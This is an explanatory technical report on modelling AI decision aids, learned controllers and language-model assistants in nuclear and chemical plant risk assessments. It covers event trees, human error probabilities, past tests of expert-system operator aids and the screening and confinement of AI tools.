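# Representing AI Decision Support and Automation in Nuclear and Process Plant Risk Models

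## How plant risk models work and where AI tools meet them

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often accidents occur at a plant by combining equipment failures and human errors. Much of Europe calls it a probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). Nuclear PRAs cover damage to the reactor core, while chemical and offshore companies use a similar method, quantitative risk assessment (QRA), for fires, explosions and toxic releases. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first built PRAs for nuclear plants in the 1970s. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024), the agency now uses them to decide what to inspect, judge how serious an equipment failure was and justify new requirements.

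In the 1980s, engineers began building expert systems, software to help control-room crews diagnose accidents. Plants now buy machine-learning tools that sort defect reports, help to diagnose alarms and answer questions about technical documents, and some developers want software to run the reactor itself. Any tool that changes how often a pump fails or a crew makes a mistake also changes the plant's risk. That change is hard to represent in the model, and a small example helps to show why.

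### One accident sequence

An analyst starts from an initiating event, a disturbance that could lead to an accident if nothing stops it. For example, a pressurized-water reactor might lose its main feedwater, the water that boils in the steam generators and carries away the reactor's heat. The reactor then shuts down automatically, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel, and the plant still has to remove that heat.

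Suppose the plant has two safeguards. The first is the auxiliary feedwater system, a smaller set of pumps that starts automatically. If it fails, the operators can use the second, "feed and bleed", in which they open relief valves on the reactor's own cooling circuit and pump cold water through it. If that fails too, the core overheats.

An event tree shows this as a series of branches, one for each safeguard. In the example, where all the numbers are invented, feedwater fails once in ten years, auxiliary feedwater fails once in a thousand demands, and feed and bleed fails once in twenty.

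| Auxiliary feedwater | Feed and bleed | Outcome | Frequency per year (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Core safe | 0.1 × 0.999 = 0.0999 |
| Fails | Works | Core safe | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.95 = 0.000095 |
| Fails | Fails | Core damage | 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.000005 |

The bottom row shows that this sequence contributes five in a million to the core damage frequency (CDF), the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor per year. A full PRA repeats this calculation for pipe breaks, power failures, fires, earthquakes and other events, then adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage.

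The 0.001 failure probability for auxiliary feedwater comes from a fault tree, which works backwards from a system failure to the combinations of smaller failures ("basic events") that would produce it. Suppose the system has two pumps and either one can do the job. The first fails to start with probability 0.02 and the second with probability 0.03, so both fail independently with probability 0.02 × 0.03 = 0.0006. Both pumps can also fail for one shared reason, because they have the same water supply, the same maintenance crew and perhaps the same design flaw. Suppose the probability of that is 0.0004. Since either route disables the system, the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets 0.001.

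Two-fifths of that total comes from the shared cause. Analysts call this a common cause failure, and it is why a second pump never adds as much safety as multiplying the pumps' failure probabilities would suggest. The same concern applies to software that several safeguards rely on, or that a company installs at all its plants.

A PRA that stops at core damage is a Level 1 PRA. Level 2 goes on to estimate how much radioactive material escapes, and Level 3 estimates the harm to health and the economic losses. At every level the result should be a spread of values, because nobody knows the inputs exactly. In its Level 3 PRA project, the NRC lists a name, description, probability and uncertainty distribution for each basic event.

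Most of the equipment numbers come from operating experience. The NRC's *Exploring Advanced Computational Tools and Techniques with Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2022) describes how Idaho National Laboratory (INL), a US government laboratory, codes the industry's operating records and uses them to update component reliabilities, initiating-event frequencies and common cause parameters. This works well for pumps because plants own many similar ones, start them often and record what happens.

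### The human part

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of a PRA that identifies the errors people might make and estimates their probabilities. Each estimate is a human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined action in a defined situation. In the example, the 0.05 for feed and bleed is mostly an HEP, because the operators have to recognise that they need it and then carry it out.

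One widely used method, SPAR-H, calculates the probability of human error by multiplication. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) explains the method to NRC analysts. The analyst splits a task into diagnosis, which is all the thinking from reading the instruments to deciding to act, and action, such as pressing a button or turning a dial. The base error probability is 0.001 for action and 0.01 for diagnosis, the latter according to an online summary titled *SPAR-H*. The analyst then multiplies each base probability by eight performance-shaping factors (PSFs), which are features of the situation that make an error more or less likely: available time, stress, complexity, experience and training, procedures, ergonomics, fitness for duty, and work processes.

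Say, again with invented multipliers, that stress doubles the chance of error in both parts and that complexity doubles it for diagnosis:

- Diagnosis: 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04
- Action: 0.001 × 2 = 0.002
- Crew fails: 0.04 + 0.002 = 0.042

Adding 0.008 for valves and pumps that fail when the crew tries to use them gives the 0.05 in the event tree.

Straight multiplication breaks down when many things go wrong at once. A diagnosis with a combined multiplier of 200 would have a "probability" of 2. SPAR-H handles this with a correction, where *N* is the base probability and *M* is the product of the multipliers:

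HEP = (*N* × *M*) / (*N* × (*M* − 1) + 1)

With *N* = 0.01 and *M* = 200 this gives about 0.67, which is at least possible.

Whaley and colleagues also suggest a lower limit of one in 100,000 for any single HEP. Men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so an analyst who claims that an operator errs only once in a million attempts is claiming that the error is about as unlikely as a fatal heart attack at the panel. That estimate also leaves out many equally unlikely ways to fail. For errors made after an accident has begun, Whaley and colleagues expect typical HEPs to lie between 0.1 and 0.0001.

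The errors can also be dependent. Suppose the crew could have restarted the auxiliary pumps by hand before resorting to feed and bleed, and each action has an HEP of 0.05. If the two are independent, the crew fails at both with probability 0.0025. If one wrong idea about the plant causes both failures, the probability is 0.05, twenty times higher. Whaley and colleagues trace this kind of dependence to mindset. It exists when a mistaken picture of the situation persists from one action to the next, and new information can break it. They consider such dependence between whole tasks exceptional and want analysts to justify it before modeling it. A tool that advises operators might correct a wrong mindset, or create one by giving a confident wrong answer.

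Boring and Blackman (2007) wrote *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* to document where the multipliers came from, because the method's main source documents gave no clear account. This was unclear even for factors like stress and training, which psychologists had studied for decades. None of the eight factors deals specifically with advice from a machine. The closest is ergonomics, which includes the adequacy of computer software and is rated from "Good" at best to "Missing/Misleading" at worst. An AI adviser (a tool that gives a diagnosis or recommendation but does not act on the plant) might deserve a "Good" rating on most days but "Missing/Misleading" during an accident.

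If an adviser halves the diagnosis error in the invented example, feed and bleed fails with probability 0.03 and the sequence contributes three in a million per year. If the adviser misleads the crew often enough to double the original error, the sequence contributes nine in a million. This threefold difference comes entirely from the multiplier applied to diagnosis error, and SPAR-H has no specific value for an adviser's effect on it.

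### Kinds of AI tool

"AI" covers several technologies that go wrong in different ways and touch different parts of the model.

In a rule-based expert system, engineers write the rules by hand, such as "if the steam generator level is falling and the feed flow is zero, suspect a loss of feedwater." An analyst can read the rules and look for gaps. The system fails when a rule is wrong or when no rule covers the plant's condition.

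A trained model for prediction or classification learns a pattern from past examples and uses it to produce a number or a category. Because nobody wrote the rule it applies, developers judge it by its error rate on test data, and that rate holds only for data that resemble the test data. ThermalLimits.ai, for example, forecasts how close a boiling-water reactor's fuel will come to its thermal limits. In September 2025, Nuclear News reported in its *ANS Winter Conference* coverage that the companies behind it had received an International Atomic Energy Agency award. Models that monitor equipment for signs of wear also belong in this group and are relevant to the basic events at the bottom of the fault tree.

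A learned controller acts on the plant by choosing valve positions or power levels to keep the process in the desired state. Its developers usually train it in simulation. It can start an accident as well as fail to stop one, so its mistakes can affect the initiating-event frequency and the safeguards together. INL and the chip company NVIDIA are working towards demonstrating an AI-driven autonomous reactor under the name PROMETHEUS, according to the trade magazine POWER.

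Large language models, trained on huge amounts of text, produce written answers to questions. Their failures are harder for a risk analyst to define than a pump's failure to start, because an answer can be right in substance but wrong in one valve number, and the same question can get different answers on different days. The analyst therefore has to decide what counts as a failure before counting how often it occurs.

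### What plants were using in late 2026

They were mostly using AI for paperwork. This matters because a nuclear plant records its faults in that paperwork.

Constellation, which runs a large fleet of US reactors, offers the best-described case. Gene Kelly, a risk manager there, explained the company's trained classifier at a 2022 conference session transcribed in the NRC's *Am I a Robot?* (2022). Staff at each site write some 5,000 to 6,000 condition reports a year to record anything that looks wrong, and almost 99 percent concern minor matters. The classifier picks out reports that might describe a failure under the NRC's rule on monitoring maintenance, and an engineer then decides whether they do. Kelly said that "the software really isn't making the failure determination", and the engineers responsible for each system still follow the daily reports as a backstop.

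Kelly also said that the tool's "misrate" had been zero for two years, but he did not say how many reports that covered or how the company would learn of a failure that both the software and the engineers had overlooked. Risk models use reliability estimates based on failure counts, so a classifier that misses pump failures could make the pumps seem more reliable than they are.

Language models came into wide use later. On 18 August 2026 Atomic Canyon (2026), a Californian company, announced that its Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available across the North American fleet. It developed NIVA with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. One of its two assistants answers plain-language questions and cites its sources, and the other searches the industry's records of past events by meaning as well as by keyword. World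 Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) lists NRC guides, industry standards and technical reports as the source material and reports that the pilot lasted six months. A related product, Neutron, connects the same kind of search to a station's own procedures and maintenance history. Diablo Canyon in California adopted an early version in 2024.

Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a help to "plant operators", which can mean either the companies that own the plants or the crew at the control panels. The distinction matters greatly for HRA. The functions Atomic Canyon has announced find and summarise documents, and none of them controls plant equipment.

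IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, surveyed the field in October 2026. According to a summary by the Chinese technology site IT之家, *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI* (2026), nearly all of the 94 US reactors had been offered AI for their operations that year, and most had accepted. The main uses were searching large archives, preparing government filings and finding out how a plant had solved an earlier problem. Trey Lauderdale, chief executive of Atomic Canyon, a large supplier, told the magazine that he did not expect AI to make decisions about plant operation in the short or long term. The other large supplier is Nuclearn, an Arizona company with more than 65 US partners. Latitude Media's *How Nuclearn is using AI to streamline nuclear development* describes the company's work on condition reports, outage planning and regulatory documents.

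Nuclearn's newest product could bear more directly on an accident than the tools described so far. On 30 July 2026 Nuclearn (2026) launched Equipment AI, which combines live sensor data with work orders, operator logs and procedures to help staff diagnose equipment problems and manage alarms. The company says that several plants already use it and respond to alarms faster. It published no figures for the change in speed or for how often the diagnosis is wrong, and a PRA would need that error rate. The announcement is mainly about engineers, but an engineer's reading of an alarm can easily reach the control room.

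Atomic Canyon plans to pilot a troubleshooting assistant before the end of 2026. On 20 August Nuclearn (2026) announced a partnership with GSE Solutions, a maker of training simulators, and its plans include "AI-assisted operator decision support". Research tools have gone further than commercial ones, but Argonne National Laboratory's diagnostic aid PRO-AID had not reached a commercial plant by April 2025, according to Slashdot's *Can AI Help Manage Nuclear Reactors?*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article. At the end of October 2026 Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reported that AI was being used for design checks and permit documents (again, office work) for the Natrium reactor in Wyoming, with experts reviewing the output.

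### The missing failure history

A PRA needs a probability for every event in it. An analyst can estimate a pump's failure probability by counting its starts and failures. For an AI adviser, the analyst needs to know how often it gives wrong advice during an accident, such as the loss of both feedwater systems, and how often the crew then follows that advice.

The invented example shows roughly how long that count would take. Main and auxiliary feedwater fail together with a frequency of 0.1 × 0.001 per reactor-year, or once in 10,000 reactor-years. Across 94 reactors, that is about once a century. Even if every US plant installed the same adviser and never changed it, nobody now working in the industry would be likely to see it used in that accident twice. Plants will change it, though, and each new version weakens the case for relying on the record of the old one. Kelly warned in 2022 that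 a model needs checking again whenever procedures, rules or plant data change.

Everyday performance is much easier to measure, and a tool may build up years of it, but it may not carry over to an accident. PRAs mostly model extraordinary situations. Simay Akar, a senior member of the engineering society IEEE, said in Communications of the ACM's *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power* that she worried about staff relying too much on models they don't fully understand, and about systems "behaving in an unexpected way under an extraordinary situation".

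## What risk analysts did with the expert-system operator aids of the 1980s

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1980s, when they built operator aids from hand-written rules instead of trained models. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania prompted this work. In March 1979 a relief valve there stuck open and let cooling water escape, but the operators believed it had closed. Because of a misleading water level, they also thought the reactor had too much water. They cut back the emergency pumps, which could have kept the core covered, and about half the core melted.

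The industry responded by rewriting its emergency procedures around symptoms, so that a crew could restore cooling or pressure without first working out what had broken. Several groups also tried to give crews computer aids.

### How the aids reasoned

The simplest operator aid was the safety parameter display, which the NRC required after the Three Mile Island accident. It put the most important readings on one screen and mostly left the crew to interpret them. Some designs also ran the readings through a decision tree and showed the operator the path to the conclusion.

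Disturbance analysis systems were meant to identify the fault behind a set of alarms. Engineers diagrammed in advance how known faults spread, for example from a stopped pump to low flow to high temperature. When alarms came in, the computer searched for a diagram that matched them, then traced it back to the first fault and forward to the probable consequences. The system was little help with a disturbance that nobody had diagrammed.

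Nelson (1982), in *REACTOR*, described an expert system that combined two approaches. He worked at EG&G Idaho, the contractor that ran what is now INL. The event-oriented approach tries to identify the accident, using rules like these two, which are invented:

- If reactor pressure is falling and radiation inside the containment building is rising, suspect a broken pipe.
- If reactor pressure is falling and radiation in a steam line is rising, suspect a leaking steam generator tube.

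If pressure is falling, the steam-line reading is high and the containment reading is normal, only the second rule applies, and the computer reports a tube leak. If the steam-line monitor is broken and reads normal instead, neither rule applies and the crew gets no diagnosis.

The function-oriented approach asks what the reactor needs and which working equipment can supply it. For this Nelson used a response tree, which sets out the different ways a system can still do its job. Take an invented system with two pumps, each with its own valve, and a pipe that connects the two lines. Water can reach the reactor by three routes:

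1. Pump A through valve A.
2. Pump B through valve B.
3. Pump B through the connecting pipe and valve A.

If pump A loses power and valve B jams shut, the computer rules out the first route because of the pump and the second because of the valve. It then recommends the third, and can do so without anyone knowing why the power failed.

A risk analyst would recognise this as an inverted fault tree, showing how a system can work instead of how it can fail. Some developers went further and used PRA techniques to build the aid. One such system, for Babcock & Wilcox reactors, had 70 rules. Expert systems therefore drew on risk models early on, but it was harder to include the expert systems in the risk models.

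In the example, if the indicator for valve B wrongly reads "open", the computer recommends the second route, which delivers no water. The operators are looking at the same indicator, so they may well agree. An analyst who treats the computer and the crew as two independent checks will therefore underestimate the probability of error.

The NRC paid for tests of the response tree. The prototype in *Experimental evaluation of an expert system for nuclear reactor operators* had colour graphics and a touch panel, and a computer simulation of the reactor drove it. *Response tree evaluation* describes a 1983 experiment in which 28 reactor operators had to line up a system to inject coolant and stop a temperature rise. Operators with the aid did no better than those without it. A test that small could miss a modest benefit, but analysts could not cite it as evidence that the aid reduced error. EG&G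 then automated the tree and ran a second experiment with trained operators, partly to give the NRC a basis for guidelines on such aids.

### EPRI's procedure tracker

EPRI's Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS) had the narrower job of suggesting which procedures applied and keeping track of the steps the operators had taken. In some emergencies at a boiling-water reactor, the crew might have to carry out actions from as many as 14 procedures at once, using flowcharts the size of engineering drawings. According to *Verification of EPRI's nuclear power plant Emergency Operating Procedure Tracking System (EOPTS)*, the boiling-water version had 601 rules and 380 plant inputs, which it updated every eight seconds.

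*Testing an expert system* (Spurgin, Orvis and colleagues, 1988) set out a plan to run control-room crews through simulated accidents with and without the tracker. Spurgin's team carried it out with professional operators at the training simulator of the Kuosheng plant in Taiwan and reported the results in 1990. Six crews took part in the first phase and twelve in the second. In each phase, half the crews had the tracker and half used paper flowcharts. Only the shift supervisor used the tracker, and the crew still operated the plant through the ordinary controls.

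The tracker crews were faster on 16 of the 18 actions whose times the team analysed, and their times were about 75 percent shorter overall. The paper crews made about twice as many errors and corrected fewer of them. The physical results below come from one scenario, a reactor coolant leak in which hydrogen built up in the containment.

| Measure | Paper flowcharts | Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the crew did not correct | 65% | 27% |
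| Average peak hydrogen concentration | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| Time with water below the top of the fuel | 325 seconds | 92.5 seconds |

These are big differences, but the error counts are not a fair comparison. The team counted any departure from the actions the tracker specified as an error. The tracker crews could see those actions, and the team told them to follow the tracker exactly. It gave the paper crews no equivalent instruction.

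The paper crews were also new to their flowcharts. One crew that studied the charts beforehand and put the important readings on the plant computer responded about as quickly as the tracker crews. Part of the tracker's apparent benefit may therefore have come from the paper crews' lack of practice. The hydrogen and water-level results are more persuasive because they don't depend on how anyone defined an error, but one scenario is limited evidence.

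The tracker also shifted the crews' most common source of error from misreading a statement in the paper procedures to communication between the supervisor and the operators at the controls. Supervisors tended to follow the accident on the tracker and neglect other displays. One ordered the same emergency depressurization twice because the screen was slow to show that it had already happened. An analyst who only lowered the diagnosis error would miss these problems.

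Results for one computerised procedure system may not hold for other systems, or even for other accidents. Converse (1995) tested a different system for the NRC in *Evaluation of the Computerized Procedures Manual II (COPMA II)*. The system reduced errors during a coolant leak but made no significant difference during a steam generator tube rupture.

### How an aid could have entered the risk model

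Analysts could have represented an operator aid with the HRA methods of the time, even though the methods had no specific entry for one. The best known method was THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published for the NRC in 1983. It had tables of HEPs for tasks such as reading a meter or following a written step, and a curve showing how the chance of a failed diagnosis falls as the crew gets more time. To represent an aid, an analyst could have chosen a lower HEP or moved along the curve, but would have had to defend the size of the change.

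EPRI's approach relied more on simulator data. It used the time crews took to respond to estimate the probability that they would respond too late. In its usual form the calculation assumes that the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve:

P(too late) = 1 − Φ( ln(*T* / *m*) / *σ* )

*T* is the time available, *m* is the median response time, *σ* measures how much crews differ, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With invented values of 20 minutes available, a median of 8 minutes and a *σ* of 0.6, the probability of responding too late is about 0.063. If an aid cuts the median to 4 minutes and nothing else changes, the probability falls to about 0.0037, roughly one-seventeenth as high.

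That is a very large reduction for an aid that only halved the response time, and Spurgin's team had measured a larger speed-up. But the formula covers only crews that respond too late. The probability that a crew quickly does the wrong thing on the computer's advice has to be estimated separately, and the Kuosheng experiment was too small to estimate it well. Even if all six tracker crews in the second phase had completed a given action correctly, the true failure probability could have been as high as 39 percent at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

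Analysts could also ask experts, and *SLIM-MAUD* (Embrey, Humphreys and colleagues, 1984) offered a structured way to do so. The experts choose the PSFs that matter for a task, weight them and rate the task on each. The analyst then converts the weighted score into an HEP by comparison with tasks whose HEPs are known. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a score of 0.2 corresponds to an HEP of 0.1 and a score of 0.8 to an HEP of 0.001, and that the logarithm of the HEP changes linearly with the score. A task scoring 0.5 then has an HEP of 0.01. If the experts decide that an aid raises the score to 0.6, the HEP falls to about 0.005. This estimate of the aid's effect is based on the experts' opinion and would need checking against crew performance.

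### What the analysts did

Spurgin and his colleagues were probably best placed to put a value on the tracker, since they had tested it and also developed HRA methods for EPRI. *Advances in human reliability analysis methodology* (Moieni, Spurgin and Singh, 1994) described two programs from that work. One calculated HEPs for use in PRAs. The other collected data from training simulators, and its potential applications included the "evaluation of operator aids", such as computerised emergency procedures. So four years after the Kuosheng results, they were still presenting the value of an aid as something for analysts to measure.

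The NRC's position was also unsettled. Its *Task HF4* records a proposal to study automation and artificial intelligence in plants. The staff considered the reliability of AI unproven for safety-related uses. But they also thought automating more of the operators' work could reduce errors and give the crew more time to think, and they intended to consider incentives for plants to adopt such automation. They moved the proposal into another work item on human factors. An analyst could reasonably cite the staff's doubts about reliability as grounds for caution, but the staff weren't setting a rule for PRAs.

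In 1994 the NRC began studying how computerised procedures might affect human and plant reliability. Orvis and Spurgin, who reported on the study in 1996, wanted thorough validation with several crews and scenarios, because the results had varied so much between crews and between scenarios. They also wanted evidence that a crew could switch smoothly to paper when the computer failed.

Analysts seem to have left open how much credit to give expert systems, rather than deciding to give them none. They had ways to adjust an HEP for an aid and some evidence that an aid could help, but no agreed value for the adjustment. There may also have been little demand for one. Kuosheng first used its tracker to help instructors follow what crews were doing, then as a training tool, and later had crews use it to respond to simulated accidents.

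Some credit for an aid could still have entered a PRA without anyone deciding to give it. If crews trained with the aid switched on and the analyst used their response times, the resulting HEP already included the aid's benefit. A further reduction for the aid would have counted that benefit twice, and the same HEP would have been too optimistic when the aid was out of service.

### Checking the software

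The NRC and EPRI did agree on how to check the software, and they jointly funded *Guidelines for the verification and validation of expert system software*, published in 1995. Verification means checking whether developers built the software correctly, and validation means checking whether it does its job in realistic conditions. The contractor, Science Applications International Corporation, assessed 134 techniques from conventional software for use on expert systems. The *Guidelines* contain 16 packages of advice and 11 sets of procedures, and most of the techniques also work for conventional software.

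The difficult part was the knowledge base, the rules and facts that the system reasons from. In *Expert system verification and validation for nuclear power industry applications*, the project's planners expected to need new techniques to certify it. A program can do some of the checking. For example, three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, so if the rules cover only seven, the program can find the missing one. It can also find two rules that give opposite advice for the same combination.

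Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible. EPRI's tracker had 380 inputs, which would give more than 10^114 combinations even if each input could only be on or off. The developers therefore had to choose which situations to test. The *Guidelines* sort test scenarios into categories such as plant and licensing scenarios, and the contractor tried the method on two expert systems for utilities. The contractor also recommended rerunning trusted scenarios to catch errors that a modification had introduced.

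None of these checks produces a failure probability by itself. An analyst could estimate a failure rate from a hundred passed scenarios only if they represented the accidents in the PRA in roughly the right proportions. Testers looking for faults usually pick difficult cases instead.

### What carries over to trained models

Most of the reasons for caution also apply to a trained model, because they had little to do with how the aid reasoned. A trained model can receive the same false valve reading as the crew, and its screen can lag behind the plant as the tracker's did. A supervisor can neglect the other displays with either kind of aid. Analysts would still need crew experiments, and would have to avoid scoring crews by how closely they followed the model's advice.

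Operator aids can also repeat mistakes in the procedures they are based on. Moieni and colleagues described a pressurized-water plant where an error in one procedure stopped 14 or 15 crews from recovering main feedwater in the simulator. The plant found and corrected the error. A tracker that repeated the procedure exactly would have led the crews to the same failure, and a model trained on examples of people following it could do the same.

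The checks on written rules are harder to apply to a trained model, which has no written rules to inspect. Engineers could also compare a procedure tracker's advice with the approved emergency procedure. A model that diagnoses faults from sensor patterns has no such standard, so developers have to create one, usually by simulating accidents with known causes.

Rule-based aids and trained classifiers can also fail differently. When no rule fits, a rule-based aid may give no diagnosis, leaving the crew in roughly the same position as without the aid. An ordinary trained classifier outputs one of its categories even when none is right, unless its developers include a way for it to give no answer. An analyst modelling the classifier therefore needs to know how often it gives a wrong answer as well as how often it fails to help.

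## Deciding whether and where an AI tool enters the risk model

Before estimating how often an AI tool is wrong, an analyst has to decide whether its mistakes matter to the PRA at all. A tool that formats meeting minutes can probably stay out, and a tool that opens valves can't. Most of the products that plants were buying in 2026 fall somewhere in between. An analyst can screen them with four questions:

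1. Where does the tool sit in relation to the control of the plant?
2. Which number in the PRA could its output change?
3. Could its output reach the plant by a route that nobody intended?
4. What limits the damage when the tool is wrong?

### Locating the tool

Andreas Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, maps the places where a plant might use AI. Bye works at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, which has studied control-room crews for decades. He defines the control loop as the functions that directly influence the state of the plant in real time, and he counts the operators as part of it. A tool can sit in one of five places:

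- The inner loop, where a controller reads a sensor and moves a valve or pump to hold something steady, such as the level in a tank. Bye cites a machine-learning agent that did this in the chemical industry, where a conventional controller could not.
- The safety loop, which shuts the plant down when something goes wrong. Engineers traditionally protect it with diverse equipment, analogue backups and mathematical checks of the design, and Bye doesn't consider it ready for AI.
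- The operator loop, where tools filter alarms, suggest diagnoses or track procedures for the crew.
- A bypass around the control room, where AI runs the plant directly, although operators may be able to interrupt it.
- Offline work such as maintenance, design and searches of past events. The users are mostly engineers, who have more time to check the output.

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan*, published in 2023, instead sorts tools by how much they do without a person. The right-hand column below is only a rough match, because Bye doesn't use the NRC's levels.

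| NRC level | Who decides | Likely place in Bye's map |
|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | People and conventional equipment | None |
| 1: Insight | A person, helped by a tool that would not affect plant safety or control | Offline |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, who vets and carries out recommendations that could affect safety | Operator loop |
| 3: Operation | The machine, with human oversight | Inner loop, or a bypass that operators can interrupt |
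| 4: Fully autonomous | The machine, with no human intervention | Bypass |

The NRC expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny, but the levels can't replace the map in a PRA. Level 1 covers only tools that would not affect safety, and whether a tool would affect safety is what the analyst is trying to find out. A learned tank controller and a learned shutdown system could also both be Level 3, yet an error in the controller might start an accident, while an error in the shutdown system would remove a safeguard.

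The NRC also distinguishes automation from autonomy. An automated system follows preset rules, such as shutting down a reactor when its pressure crosses a fixed limit. Training determines when an autonomous system acts and what it does. PRAs have long included fixed-rule automation, so an analyst can't assume that a number for a fixed-rule controller still applies after a learned one replaces it.

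### Finding the number it could change

HRA already divides human actions by when they happen. Bye (2024), in *Human Success*, uses the International Atomic Energy Agency's categories: actions that leave equipment unavailable before an accident, actions that start one, and actions after it has begun. If the analyst adds the reliability of the equipment itself, there are four places to look:

- Initiating event frequency: a controller that starves the steam generators of water causes a loss of feedwater.
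- Equipment reliability: a monitor that misses a worn bearing leaves a pump more likely to fail when the plant needs it.
- Errors made before the accident: a planning tool that omits the step for reopening a valve after a test can leave auxiliary feedwater blocked until someone notices.
- Operator response: an adviser makes the crew more or less likely to start feed and bleed in time.

Some tools can change the estimate without changing the plant, as Constellation's condition-report classifier would if it overlooked pump failures.

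A rough calculation can show whether an effect is large enough to model. In the invented feedwater example, the two auxiliary pumps had a probability of 0.0004 of failing together from a shared cause. Suppose one AI tool monitors both pumps and misses the same kind of wear on each, doubling that probability to 0.0008. The probability that auxiliary feedwater fails then rises from 0.001 to 0.0014, and the sequence's contribution rises 40 percent, from five in a million per year to seven, even though the tool only monitors the pumps. If a deliberately pessimistic assumption barely changes the total, the analyst can leave the tool out and record why.

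### Hidden links

Bye gives several reasons not to exclude offline tools from the risk model too quickly, even though they are the easiest to dismiss. Maintenance can leave a latent fault, which has no effect until the equipment is needed in an accident. AI-assisted design could do the same if the model relies on an assumption that doesn't hold in the real plant, and operators would have to deal with the result years later. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), which the safety consultancy wrote for the UK's nuclear regulator, classes predictive maintenance as advice to the user. A technician might act on that advice by skipping an inspection of a pump that the software rated healthy.

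A tool's role can also change. Software that searches past events is offline while an engineer uses it to plan next month's repairs. Bye points out that a plant could later connect it to a system that advises the control room, or to a centre where experts adjust the process remotely. He would then treat it like any other source of advice in the control loop. The software might be identical in both roles, so the analyst has to screen each use separately. The industry's NIVA assistant, for instance, would need a new screening if shift supervisors began consulting it during alarms.

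Updates are another reason to repeat the screening. With conventional software, engineers can often show that a small correction has not affected the rest of the program. Adelard warns that retraining a model can change its behaviour in ways that seem unrelated to the new data, so plant staff should expect new errors as well as fewer old ones. An analyst who screened version 3 of a tool therefore can't assume that version 4 belongs in the same place in the PRA.

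### Confinement

An analyst has much less to prove about a tool whose surroundings keep its mistakes harmless. Bye calls this confinement. If engineers limit what a controller can read and do, they can test it for that one job, and other equipment can handle the consequences if the controller fails. Bye does not specify what criteria a plant should use to show that a tool is confined.

Adelard comes closer to offering a test. Engineers have to know every output the tool can produce, and the plant has to be safe for all of them. They can guarantee the range with conventional software that caps a value, or with a physical stop that prevents a valve from opening too far. If the tool sets several values at once, every combination has to be safe. A random number generator with capped outputs would also pass, as Adelard notes, so engineers still need a separate reason to think the AI is worth having.

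Limiting each output may not prevent problems that develop over time. Adelard warns that learned components can be oversensitive to noise in their inputs and make an otherwise steady signal oscillate. A valve might be safe in every position but still wear out from constantly moving between them.

The plant must also show that the safeguards work whatever the tool does. Even a diagnostic program with no connection to the shutdown system can affect shutdown, because an operator who reads its output might decide not to shut the reactor down. A learned controller and a safety system can also fail together if both read the same faulty instrument. In the Boeing Max 8 accidents, as Bye describes them, the automation worked as designed but received bad data from a faulty instrument.

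Winther and Fredriksen (2025), in *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI*, show how a plant might arrange its equipment to support a claim of confinement. Their preferred design keeps the plant's independent safety function and its old controller, and adds the AI alongside them. A monitor tracks the state of the plant and selects either the AI or the old controller in every cycle of the control loop.

Some plants have no independent safety function and rely on the controller itself for safety. Winther and Fredriksen would then require evidence for three claims:

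- The monitor hands control back before the plant becomes unsafe.
- The old controller can keep the plant safe from that point.
- Neither the AI nor the monitor can make the old controller fail.

Whether the first claim holds depends on how fast the process changes. A large tank that takes an hour to overflow gives the monitor plenty of time, but a fast pressure rise may not.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, also want assurance to focus on using AI safely rather than on proving that the AI itself is safe. This seems more practical for a plant, but a confined tool still belongs in the PRA, because a PRA counts each occasion on which a safety function has to act. Winther and Fredriksen describe misbehaviour by an AI controller as mainly a reliability problem when an independent safety function exists, because it usually makes the safety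 function act more often.

Suppose that a learned controller causes one extra loss of main feedwater every 20 years, in addition to the existing one every ten years. With the same hypothetical safeguards as before, the frequency of core damage from this sequence rises from 5 to 7.5 in a million per year. If a shared level sensor also stops auxiliary feedwater from starting in one of every hundred of those extra events, the total rises to about 32 in a million per year. More than three-quarters of that total comes from the shared sensor, so an analyst with limited time should probably study the sensor's wiring before the neural network.

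Confinement also affects whether a tool can keep learning after the plant installs it. Winther and Fredriksen would allow this because their monitor treats the AI as a black box. Adelard would restrict it to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might learn to do. The two positions are similar because both rely on limits outside the AI. But a controller that keeps learning may trip the safety function twice one year and ten times the next, so past counts are a poor basis for an initiating event frequency.

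### Four tools

The table applies the screening questions to four hypothetical tools. The levels are judgements, since the NRC has not classified these examples.

| Tool | Place and likely NRC level | What it could change in the PRA | What to check | Screening result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pump monitor | Offline; Level 1, or 2 if the pump matters to safety | Pump failure probability; maintenance errors before an accident | Whether one model watches several pumps; whether staff skip inspections because of it | Include if it changes maintenance of a pump in the PRA |
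| Alarm filter | Operator loop; Level 2 if the crew can see every alarm | Operator response; initiating events, if it hides an early warning | Whether it hides alarms or only sorts them | Include wherever the crew relies on the filtered alarms |
| Diagnosis adviser | Operator loop; Level 2 | Operator response, often for several actions in a row | Whether it reads the same sensors as the crew | Include if the crew may use it during an accident |
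| Learned level controller | Inner loop; Level 3 | Initiating event frequency; a safeguard, if they share equipment | Limits on its outputs; shared sensors, valves and power | Include as a cause of the initiating event, even if confined |

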